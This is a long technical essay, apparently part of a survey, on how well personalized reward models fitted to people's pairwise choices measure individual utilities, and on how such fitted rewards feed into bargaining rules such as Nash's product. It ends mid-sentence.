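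A simulation by Zhong and colleagues used 24 parties, 24 features and a three-dimensional subspace. Joint estimation led to better collective policies than separate estimation at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. This supports sharing information across parties, but even the smallest sample had more than six comparisons per feature for each party. The parties also fell into three clusters of equal size, which makes the shared structure easier to find than it might be among real people.

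Once the subspace is known, the model has only r weights to estimate for a new person. Sharing the subspace can't remove the need to estimate these weights, so with five features the figures of 107 and 2,700 choices still apply unless the model also shrinks the estimates towards those of other people.

### More people or more choices from each

A developer who can afford a fixed number of comparisons has to decide how to divide them between people. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that favours asking as many people as possible. It limits the difference between a reward model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who make n choices each, and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

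[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))] / (3m), where g = log(2/δ).

V₁ is the variance of the loss across one person's choices, averaged over people. V₂ is the variance of people's average losses. More choices from the same raters reduce only V₁'s contribution, while more raters reduce both contributions.

Suppose that V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and that the developer can pay for 10,000 choices. The bound is 0.006 with one choice from each of 10,000 raters and 0.043 with 100 choices from each of 100 raters. Unlimited choices from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. For any fixed number of choices, the bound is smallest with one choice per rater.

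This advice is sensible for measuring how well a model predicts the population's choices, but not for estimating Hugo's utility function. The bound concerns an average over everyone, to which Hugo contributes almost nothing. From a dataset with one choice per person, the developer would learn only that Hugo once picked a over b, which is compatible with a slight preference, a strong one or a mistake.

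The bound also applies to a model chosen in advance. When training selects the model, Barreto and colleagues add a term for the number of substantially different models it could have selected. In their most general version, the logarithm of that number can grow in proportion to the number of users, because each user may have a different reward function. If nobody makes more than one choice, the data contain no links between choices by the same person, which reveal how tastes differ. Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling raters with replacement, but in a large population few people would appear more than once.

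To estimate utilities for bargaining among principals, a developer could first learn shared features from a large crowd, using a few choices linked to each member. The developer could then fit each principal's weights to many more choices made by that principal.

### Choices per person in public datasets

Most public datasets lack this depth. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers in the first turn of a conversation and two in each later turn. They rated 68,371 answers across 27,172 turns, or about 46 answers and 18 turns per person. People rated each answer only once, so the data can't be used to measure how consistently they would judge the same pair.

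PRISM's ratings range from 1 to 100, so a single judgment can express strength of preference. The researchers collected ratings partly for this reason, since one can turn ratings into a ranking but not the reverse. They acknowledge that ratings take more effort to give, which adds noise, and are harder to compare between people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap makes it easier to compare people's tastes, but measuring one person's consistency would require that person to repeat a comparison. The 200 users whom Eldagla and colleagues studied made a median of 225 choices each.

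Aiyer and Shao report that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The Reddit summaries have the most data per person. Cai and colleagues kept the 40 workers who had labelled at least 50 pairs, and these workers had labelled about 3,750 each.

The table applies the earlier formula to these numbers. It assumes five known features, a typical p of 0.75 and independent choices, and treats each turn in PRISM as one choice.

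| Dataset | Choices per person | Error in predicted reward differences |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, January 2024 | 2.7 | Too few choices to fit five weights |
| PRISM | 18 | 1.2 |
| Community Alignment, 200 selected users | 225 | 0.34 |
| Reddit summaries, 40 workers | 3,750 | 0.08 |

The true difference at p = 0.75 is 1.10, so the error for PRISM is larger than the quantity being estimated. Shrinkage and well-chosen questions would reduce the average error, but assuming five known features is optimistic. If a developer fitted 1,000 separate weights to a Reddit worker's 3,750 choices, the error would again be 1.2.

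### Why few-shot accuracy levels off early

Papers on personalization often report that a few choices are enough. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a language model that reads a few of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user's tastes with a weighted list of criteria, and scores new answers against the list. They tested it with different numbers of past choices on data from 131 Chatbot Arena users.

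| Past choices per user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 points |

The researchers used three choices, arguing that this is the minimum needed to judge whether a person's preferences are consistent. A pooled model that ignored the user's identity reached 67.2% after training on data from the same source, and the personalized model did worse than this with one or two choices. The benchmark also favours personalization, because its creators selected data that seemed especially suitable for it.

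Other results show smaller gains from more data. On the Reddit summaries, Cai and colleagues gave their method up to 50 choices from each new worker. It predicted 69.0% of the workers' other choices, compared with 67.8% for a pooled model that used the same pretrained network to represent the summaries. Its accuracy was still rising as they added choices.

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained a personalized language model on everyone's PRISM feedback, with an embedding for each user as in Li and colleagues, and a pooled model on the same data without embeddings. Participants who had given some of that feedback then chose between first responses from four models without knowing which was which. They picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement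 over the original model came from the pooled feedback, as one would expect if 18 turns reveal only a little about each person.

Utility estimates may still be imprecise even where accuracy levels off after a few choices. A model that predicts Hugo's future choices by following the majority of his past ones has an expected accuracy of 62.5% after one choice, 67.2% after three and 72.6% after nine. No model can exceed 75%, because Hugo picks a 75% of the time. After nine choices, accuracy has almost leveled off, but the standard error of his utility difference is still 0.77. Another 520 choices would reduce that error to 0.1 but raise accuracy by only about 2.5 points. A developer who stops collecting data when accuracy levels off may therefore know which answers Hugo prefers but have little idea how much he would give up to get them.

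## Tests of whether fitted rewards measure a person's preferences

Researchers usually judge an individual reward model by its accuracy, the share of a person's held-out choices that it predicts correctly. The best published models are a few percentage points more accurate than a pooled model on real people's choices. Even a much larger gain would be little evidence about utilities, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher reward. Calibration, repeated choices and people's own ratings can provide better evidence, but few studies of personalization use them.

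### Accuracy on Chatbot Arena and PRISM

The benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM contributors, each with at least five pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini picked out questions on which tastes might matter, and the benchmark includes only pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better answer. The median user has seven pairs in the Arena data and 22 in PRISM. The model being tested receives some of each test user's choices as examples and predicts the others.

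In their own method, SynthesizeMe, a language model guesses why a user made certain choices and keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices. It then writes a short description of the user. The reward model takes this description and a few of the user's past choices as input. Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark to test P-GenRM, the model that scores answers against a written list of the user's criteria. The table shows results for Llama models with eight billion parameters.

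| Model | Arena, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | Arena, Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 63.3% ± 0.6 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 | 58.1% ± 2.6 | 58.3% ± 0.7 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 | 57.3% ± 2.5 | 56.7% ± 1.2 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 | 69.8% ± 2.0 | 62.8% ± 0.9 |
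| P-GenRM | – | – | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 24 scorings | – | – | 75.9% ± 1.7 | 68.1% ± 0.7 |

The margins in the first two columns are 95% intervals. Those in the last two are standard errors over five runs, and doubling them gives a rough 95% interval.

SynthesizeMe beats the pooled model by 1 to 3 points on Arena but does slightly worse than it on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their gains are within the margin of error. P-GenRM gains 5.5 points on Arena and about 2 on PRISM. These gains rise to 8.7 and 4.8 points when it combines 16 scorings based on the user's own choices with 8 based on the choices of similar users.

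VPL and PAL do much worse than the pooled model, but the comparison is unfair to them because the pooled model could train on the full datasets, while they could use only people with enough choices to serve as examples. A developer with this data would do better to ignore who made each choice than to use VPL or PAL, but the result doesn't show that this information is useless.

P-GenRM's advantage may also come from something other than personal tastes, since it writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer and the pooled model doesn't. One result suggests that the user's own history matters. When Zhang and colleagues based the scores only on similar users' choices, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, both below the pooled model. But other users' choices may have misled the model, so the fall doesn't measure how much the user's own history adds.

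PRISM contributors described their ideal chatbot before they started, so inferred preferences can also be compared with what people say they want. GPT-4o-mini judged that SynthesizeMe's description of a user matched that user's own statement 56.1% of the time, and a randomly chosen user's statement 46–47% of the time, so the descriptions contain some personal information, but not much. When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the weights that contributors themselves had put on qualities such as factuality and creativity, its accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.4% to 63.6%.

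### Pairs written to fit a user's wishes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shortage of choices per person by constructing pairs of answers. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's wishes. Answers that covered the points averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 out of five, and answers that avoided them averaged between 1.4 and 1.5.

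No model exceeded 76% in any of the three subject areas when the benchmark came out in April 2026, though stronger models have appeared since.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained on the benchmark's data | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| InternLM2 7B, an existing pooled reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
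| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

Each area has between 767 and 1,074 questions, so sampling error alone gives each figure a 95% margin of about three points. VPL therefore shows a real gain over the pooled model trained on the same data in two areas (9.8 and 6.1 points) and no gain in the third.

However, the two best models in the table received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes partly overlap with what most people want from an answer. The answers that avoided the user's points were also a little less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0. In addition, Gemini was judging text it had written itself. A score of 76% on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model has captured the person's preferences. Ma and colleagues do find that the scores predict how well a reward model selects answers or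 trains a policy, and do so better than scores on earlier personalized benchmarks. But the data include only one question per user and no actual choices, so nobody could use them to estimate an individual's utilities.

### When annotators mostly agree

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. The third contained the choices of the five most active workers who had compared Reddit summaries. On that dataset, every method did about equally well except one that put retrieved examples in a language model's prompt, which did worse. Personalization therefore brought almost no gain over a pooled model, although these workers had labelled far more pairs than anyone in PRISM.

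This is partly because each worker sided with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, which left little for a personal model to learn. On the synthetic data, where users disagreed sharply, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the room for personalization is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently a person labels the same pair. They couldn't measure that consistency for the Reddit workers, because nobody had labelled the same pair twice.

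An average over users can also hide a failure to represent a minority. One of the eight simulated users in the PersonalLLM dataset agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model misjudged this user's preferences. A separate model for the user represented them correctly, while P-RLHF, which shares most of its parameters between users, was only partly successful. To check for the same problem, Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users' choices into groups with similar preferences, some with as few as 18 choices. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% between groups, but its average barely changed when every group had equal weight, so that average was not due to the large groups alone.

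Fitting an existing reward model to one person on the synthetic datasets lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning, in some cases by 20%. If someone's recorded choices are mostly about style, the fitted rewards may be a very poor measure of how much that person cares whether an answer is safe or correct.

### Why accuracy is weak evidence about utilities

Suppose Ines has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C, and a consistency of 1. The table compares three sets of fitted rewards for her, with each pair of answers appearing equally often. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to her actual choice. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

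| Rewards for A, B, C | Accuracy | Predicted chance of B over A | Log loss | B's position between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (correct) | 78% | 73% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 0, 10, 20 | 78% | 99.995% | 2.59 | 50% |
| 0, 0.25, 2 | 78% | 56% | 0.55 | 12.5% |

Multiplying Ines's rewards by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but makes every prediction nearly certain. Any other change that keeps the order of the answers, such as the one in the last row, also leaves the accuracy at 78%. A benchmark that reports only accuracy can't distinguish between these models.

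Log loss does distinguish them, but it penalizes the second model more than the third, whose error is more harmful. The second model's error would do no harm in a bargain, because Nash's rule ignores the unit of each person's utility. The third model would distort the bargain because it makes B look barely better than A when B is halfway between A and C. A researcher who wants to test utilities should therefore fit one scale factor for each person before comparing models. This lowers the second model's log loss to 0.51, the same as the correct model's, but lowers the third model's only to 0.54.

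Accuracy on ordinary pairs may also be a poor guide to how well a reward model picks the best answer from many, as a bargaining rule must do with policies. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) sampled growing numbers of answers and measured how closely each matched text the user had written. The best available match kept improving as the pool grew, but the answers selected by the best of four existing reward models stopped getting closer almost at once. Those were pooled models and the target was overlap in wording, so the result may not carry over to individual reward models. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) cites work by Rezk and colleagues on a personalized benchmark, where the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and that of the resulting policy was only 0.08 to 0.31.

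### Calibration for one person

A reward model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual frequency, and average the gaps. *RewardUQ* and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) apply this measure to reward models.

Good calibration on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a model measures strength of preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an average calibration gap of 26.7 percentage points for a model with 69.6% accuracy on RewardBench, and 5.2 points for one with 90.9%. RewardBench treats one answer in each pair as correct. The second model's probabilities therefore reflect how likely it is to identify the correct answer. A perfect model would give that answer a probability of 100% even if people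 barely preferred it.

Individual choices are a better target, but only if the researcher examines people separately, because predictions can be calibrated for a population and still be wrong about everyone in it. Lee and colleagues found that their model was well calibrated on PRISM, but PRISM has so few choices per person that this result can only be an average over many people, so it doesn't rule out the problem.

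Testing one person is difficult because chance alone produces large gaps between predicted and observed choice rates. If a model correctly predicts that someone will pick the favoured answer 75% of the time, the observed rate over 20 held-out choices will still differ from 75% by an average of 8 percentage points. Dividing the 20 choices evenly among five bins raises the average gap in each bin to 16 points. A more practical test would fit one scale factor for each person, then combine everyone's choices and group them by the size of the rescaled reward difference. If people picked the favoured answer less often than predicted when the difference was large and more often when it was small, the rewards would exaggerate strong preferences relative to mild ones.

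Published calibration tests of reward models generally pool different people's choices, so whether fitted rewards measure one person's preferences remains largely untested. Even good calibration results for an individual would depend on the assumed form of the noise, and they wouldn't show that the fitted utilities predict that person's choices between gambles.

### Fitting the same person twice

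A researcher can also split one person's choices at random into two halves, fit a reward function to each half, and correlate the reward differences the two functions give for new pairs. If the correlation is ρ, a standard formula estimates the reliability of a fit to all the choices as 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Under the assumptions used earlier to compare datasets (five known features and no shrinkage), ρ would be about 0.29 and the reliability about 0.45 for a person with 18 choices, as in PRISM. With 225 choices, as in Community Alignment, the reliability would be about 0.91.

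Shrinkage can greatly inflate the correlation in this test. A pooled model gives a person the same rewards from either half of their choices, so the correlation is perfect even though the rewards contain no information specific to that person. The researcher can avoid this by subtracting the population's rewards and correlating only the personal deviations. The rewards fitted to Ines's two halves should also resemble each other more than either set resembles another person's.

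Some published split-half figures measure the stability of a group's combined judgment, which can be high even if no individual's utilities are reliable. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of paintings. When the researchers divided the experts into two halves, the halves' rankings correlated at 0.84 for choices and 0.76 for ratings. Eldagla and colleagues likewise divided the users of Community Alignment when they tested their population direction.

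A high correlation between the rewards fitted to two halves of one person's data would still miss some errors. If the model uses the wrong features or assumes the wrong noise distribution, it makes the same mistake in both halves.

### Asking again after a delay

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a test of whether people stand by their choices. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). This seems to be the longest delay in any published test of choices between AI answers, but several weeks would be better because people can remember some of their choices after three days.

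The agreement rate limits how accurate any model can be. The formula applied earlier to PRISM-X gives a maximum accuracy of 80% if people are equally consistent on every pair, but the maximum could be as low as 68% if their consistency varies from pair to pair. If PRISM contributors are about as consistent as these ten people, P-GenRM's 68.1% could be anywhere from at the limit to about 12 points below it. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the study also counted a change to "about the same" as disagreement.

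Participants had also said how strong each preference was. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to utility gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so the estimated gap is larger where participants reported a stronger preference, as it should be if choice noise measures strength of preference. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. A larger version of this study would be one of the most useful tests of cardinality, and it would need no new methods.

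The researchers then trained a reward model on the "much better" choices. It scores answers on about a dozen criteria, including whether they suitably use what is known about the user, and weights the criteria the same way for everyone. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people outside the training data, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. By the same calculation as before, the limit for these choices is between 74% and 85%. The model achieved this without learning anyone's individual weights, so much of what looks like personal taste may be a shared view about when personal information belongs in an answer.

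Consistency is higher when comparisons are repeated within a single session. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs of paintings for each expert, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Only 0.1% to 4.5% of an expert's triples of paintings contained a cycle of preferences, which no utility function can represent. The experts applied a detailed rubric, and ordinary users comparing chatbot answers may be less consistent.

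### Ratings as a check

A rating gives strength of preference directly, without inferring it from inconsistent choices. If a person's fitted rewards and ratings both measure the same cardinal utility, plotting one against the other should give a straight line, apart from noise. The line's slope and height don't matter, because each scale's unit and zero are arbitrary. If the line bends, at least one of the two measures must have the wrong ratios of utility differences.

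PRISM is of limited use for checking whether choices agree with ratings, because its pairs come from its ratings. Ryan and colleagues, for example, turned every set of rated answers into pairs and dropped those in which the ratings were less than 10% apart, so the choices necessarily agree with the ratings. An independent check needs people who both rate answers and choose between them. Their ratings and choices often conflict, as ratings and rankings did in PRISM-X. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which ratings and rankings from the same annotators disagreed on a substantial share of items.

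In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) use utility theory to analyse problems with ratings. Averaging ratings across annotators assumes that a 4 represents the same utility for everyone, but each person's utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, even when everyone uses the same rating scale.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that coarse rating scales can reverse a preference. Suppose Ines rates each answer by rounding its utility to her to the nearest whole number. One chatbot's answers are always worth 2.6, so she rates them 3. Half of another chatbot's answers are worth 2.4 and half are worth 3.4, so she rates them 2 and 3. The second chatbot has a higher mean utility (2.9 against 2.6) but a lower mean rating (2.5 against 3).

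Rating habits varied widely among the painting experts. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the three categories of painting. But all the experts had seen reference paintings for each score level and could consult them at any time, so clear instructions evidently don't remove such habits. An expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s also discards information about compromises that a bargaining rule needs, and rescaling the scores later can't restore it.

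Choices were a better source than ratings for the order of the paintings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly, compared with 28.7% when the researchers derived the choices from ratings. The distances between paintings were less certain, because two reasonable methods gave noticeably different spacings from the same choices. Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into scores from 1 to 5, separately using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and the Elo system from chess. The scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers anchored both methods to a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, but some of that improvement is automatic because both methods used the same anchors.

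### An offset and a slope for each rater

PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, is a method for correcting differences in rating habits. Raj starts with a reward model trained on pooled PRISM choices and assumes that rater j's rating of an answer is

aⱼ · r(answer) + bⱼ + error,

where r is the shared reward. The offset bⱼ is higher for generous raters, and the slope aⱼ is higher for those who spread their ratings widely. The method estimates both from the person's own ratings and then shrinks them towards the population average, with the same formula that combined Carla's answers with other people's.

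For 1,394 PRISM contributors, this reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, a reduction of 8.6% (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). Five ratings per person were enough to improve on a common offset and slope, whereas separate estimates without shrinkage needed 20 to match the common ones. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities when unusual people matter to the decision.

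Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Correcting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their scores whatever they are rating. Age, education, politics and other recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in offsets and slopes, so a developer couldn't replace individual estimates with group averages.

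PEBS stretches and shifts each user's scale, which doesn't change the order of two answers as long as the slope is positive. Accuracy in predicting choices was therefore 68.3% both with and without the correction. The log loss for choices fell by 5.7%, but the typical pair barely changed and a minority of users accounted for the gain. This gain must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

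PEBS uses an offset and a slope to adjust only the zero and the unit of each person's scale, which matter least to a bargaining rule. Every rater otherwise has the same reward function r, so two people with positive slopes would rank every policy and every gamble the same way and have nothing to bargain about. In the PRISM data, only one of 1,394 contributors had a negative slope, which would reverse that person's preferences.

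The remaining error of 23 points is more relevant because it includes every personal taste that the shared reward leaves out, along with random variation in people's ratings and any nonlinearity in the relation between rating and reward. Replacing r with a reward function fitted separately to each person's choices, and testing it on ratings of other answers, would show whether individual reward models capture any of those tastes.

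## Using fitted rewards in a bargain

After fitting a reward function for each principal, a developer must choose a bargaining rule, and this choice determines which faults in the rewards matter. Choice data do not identify the zero or the unit of each person's utility. Some rules are unaffected by the choice of unit, and others by the choice of zero.

### Four rules and one rescaling

Suppose Jana and Leo must agree on one of three policies. Compared with disagreement, policy X gives Jana a gain of 4 and Leo a gain of 1, Y gives each of them 2.6, and Z gives Jana 1 and Leo 4. Nash's rule picks the policy with the largest product of gains. The utilitarian rule picks the one with the largest sum, and the egalitarian rule picks the one whose smaller gain is largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each person's gain by the largest gain they could get from any agreement that both prefer to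 disagreement, then picks the policy whose smaller fraction is largest.

All four rules choose Y. The table gives their scores for X, Y and Z before and after tripling all of Jana's utilities.

| Rule | Scores before | Scores after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4, 6.76, 4 | 12, 20.28, 12 | Y |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.25, 0.65, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.65, 0.25 | Y |
| Utilitarian | 5, 5.2, 5 | 13, 10.4, 7 | X |
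| Egalitarian | 1, 2.6, 1 | 1, 2.6, 3 | Z |

Tripling Jana's scale triples every Nash product and leaves every Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction unchanged, so the outcome under each of these rules stays the same. The utilitarian rule now selects Jana's favourite because her larger numbers are treated as larger stakes, while the egalitarian rule selects Leo's because the same numbers make Jana appear to be doing well already. *Fair Bargains* classes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules as scale-dependent.

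This dependence is a serious problem for fitted rewards, because Jana's numbers would also triple if she chose three times as consistently without caring any more than before. Her carefulness would then work to her advantage under the utilitarian rule and to her disadvantage under the egalitarian rule.

Ignoring the unit also has a drawback, because Nash's rule would still choose Y if Jana really had a hundred times as much at stake. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes a related criticism of the whole theory, which is that it treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point, whatever they are about. One principal's dislike of emojis can therefore count as much as another's need for accurate medical advice.

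Adding a constant to all of Jana's utilities, including her utility for disagreement, changes none of her gains, so it doesn't affect the choice under any of the four rules. But adding 5 only to her utilities for X, Y and Z, while leaving disagreement at zero, moves the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian choices to Z. The utilitarian choice remains Y because each policy's total rises by the same amount.

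### Putting disagreement on the same scale

Kıbrıs requires the disagreement point to be one of the feasible outcomes, reasoning that the parties can always agree to disagree. Fitted rewards add a practical reason to include it, because a person's choices determine only differences in utility between options linked by a chain of comparisons. If nobody compares an answer with the disagreement outcome, the data contain nothing about how much anyone gains from an agreement.

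The comparisons also have to cover different prompts. Shirali and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant in a reward can depend on the prompt as well as on the type of user. This constant cancels from a gain only if the model scores both the proposed outcome and the disagreement outcome for the same prompt.

This is easy if disagreement means that the current chatbot stays in use, because the developer can include its answers among those that annotators compare. If disagreement means having no chatbot, annotators would need an option such as "no answer" for each prompt and would have to imagine what they would do without one. If it means that each group trains its own model, any answer shown to annotators would represent that outcome poorly.

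Someone also has to choose the disagreement outcome. In Nash's theory, either party can cause disagreement by refusing to sign, but annotators can't, so the developer normally chooses this outcome and thereby partly determines the result of the bargain. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies problems with no given disagreement outcome. Extended versions of Nash's conditions then lead to a rule that chooses the solution and the reference point together to maximize the product of the parties' gains from the reference point to the solution.

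This removes the developer's discretion over the disagreement point, but it lets bad options that nobody would choose change the result. Suppose that the list for Jana and Leo also includes an outcome worth 0 to both, and that any listed outcome can be the reference point. The rule then uses that outcome as the reference and selects Y. If a policy worth −10 to Jana and 0 to Leo is added to the list, it becomes the reference point. The products are then 14 for X, 32.8 for Y and 44 for Z, so the rule selects Z, which is worse for Jana than Y.

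### Does the missing zero rule out Nash's product?

By Shirali and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards ranks answers the same way no matter where each type's zero is set. Multiplying the rewards instead can change the ranking when a zero moves. For example, answers with rewards (4, 1) and (1, 4) have equal products, but adding 1 to the first type's rewards makes the products 5 and 8.

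Their proof writes f for the formula that turns the types' rewards for an answer into a score. It takes the requirement to mean that the difference between two scores depends only on the difference between the two lists of rewards:

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

for all r₁, r₂ and c. Setting c = −r₁ shows that f(r) equals f(0) + ψ(r), and substituting this back gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). If f is continuous or monotone, ψ must be a weighted sum. The initial step is a little too strong, because a ranking doesn't determine the size of differences between scores. The exponential of a weighted sum, for example, also passes the test. But it ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum does, so the substance of the result survives.

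The reply is that Nash's product uses gains over the disagreement outcome, so the constants cancel. This version, which Zhong and colleagues also give, falls outside the proposition because an answer's score depends on the reward of the disagreement outcome as well as its own. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count falls outside it in the same way, and they blame Borda count's defects on this dependence on other answers. But Borda count depends on whichever answers the developer happened to sample, whereas the only other outcome Nash's product depends on is the disagreement outcome, which matters to the parties for its own sake.

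Their argument also counts against the average reward they recommend. They assume that every type follows the same logistic function, which fixes the unit of each type's rewards. If types can differ in how consistently they choose, the unit is as arbitrary as the zero. Scaling up one type's rewards can then change how a weighted sum ranks the options, unless the sum gives all the weight to one type. This is a reason to prefer Nash's rule to an average. The disagreement point should still be measured, because the zero is arbitrary.

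### When the disagreement point is slightly wrong

Measuring the disagreement point replaces an arbitrary constant with an estimate, which has some error. Suppose the developer overstates Jana's disagreement utility by 0.73, the standard error found earlier for one utility difference after ten repetitions. Her apparent gains then fall to 3.27 for X, 1.87 for Y and 0.27 for Z.

If the parties can choose only among the three policies, the products are 3.27, 4.86 and 1.08, and Y still wins. If they can also choose lotteries, a probability q of X and otherwise Y has the product

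(1.87 + 1.4q)(2.6 − 1.6q),

which is largest at q ≈ 0.14. Jana's true expected gain rises from 2.6 to 2.80 and Leo's falls to 2.37. The error helps Jana because she seems to gain less from any agreement, and the product responds most to the smallest gains. Understating her disagreement utility by the same amount would put about 11% on Z instead.

Without lotteries, Y remains the choice unless the developer overstates Jana's disagreement utility by more than 1.73 or understates it by more than 1.97. When the list of policies is short, small errors therefore don't affect the outcome, but an error just beyond either limit changes the whole outcome.

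Errors cause more trouble when there are many principals, because Nash's rule excludes every policy that makes someone worse off than they would be under disagreement. Suppose a policy gives each of 1,000 people a true gain of 1, and the estimate of each gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.73. About 85 people would appear to lose, so the rule would reject the policy even though it benefits everyone.

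### The pessimistic Nash algorithm

Zhong and colleagues designed an algorithm that accounts for such errors. They first circulated the paper in March 2024 and have since revised it.

1. Fit shared features and separate weights for each party, using a record of which party made each choice.
2. Around each party's fitted weights, mark out a confidence set of other weights that the party's choices don't rule out. The low-rank error bound determines its size.
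3. For every policy, find the lowest average reward that any weights in a party's confidence set would give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest product of these lowest values.

A policy with estimated values of 3 for both parties and a margin of 0.2 scores 2.8² = 7.84. It beats a policy with estimates of 3.5 and a margin of 1, which scores 2.5² = 6.25. The algorithm therefore avoids policies that look good only because there is little data about them.

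Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's welfare, measured by the geometric mean of the parties' values, approaches that of the best deterministic policy as the number of choices grows. The bound is weaker when the comparisons contain little information about the best policy's answers. They also prove that no other deterministic policy can raise one party's value by more than a certain percentage without lowering another's. That percentage grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the guarantee is weak for a bargain among thousands of people.

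Pessimism can also shift the outcome between the parties. If Jana has made so few choices that the algorithm subtracts 0.73 from her value for every policy, this has the same effect as overstating her disagreement utility by 0.73. Jana and Leo would still get Y, because the algorithm considers only deterministic policies, but with lotteries available the bargain would move towards the person the developer knows least about. Shrinkage has the opposite effect when that person has unusual tastes, moving the bargain towards the majority.

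### The constant that stands in for disagreement

Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant, C₀, to every reward and use it in place of a measured disagreement point. They require C₀ to be greater than BL, where B is the maximum length of a party's weight vector and L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector, so that every reward stays above zero.

In bargaining terms, this puts disagreement below the worst reward that any permitted weights could give to any answer. The parties bargain as if disagreement were worse for each of them than anything the chatbot could do. If C₀ is very large, the rule also becomes almost utilitarian, because

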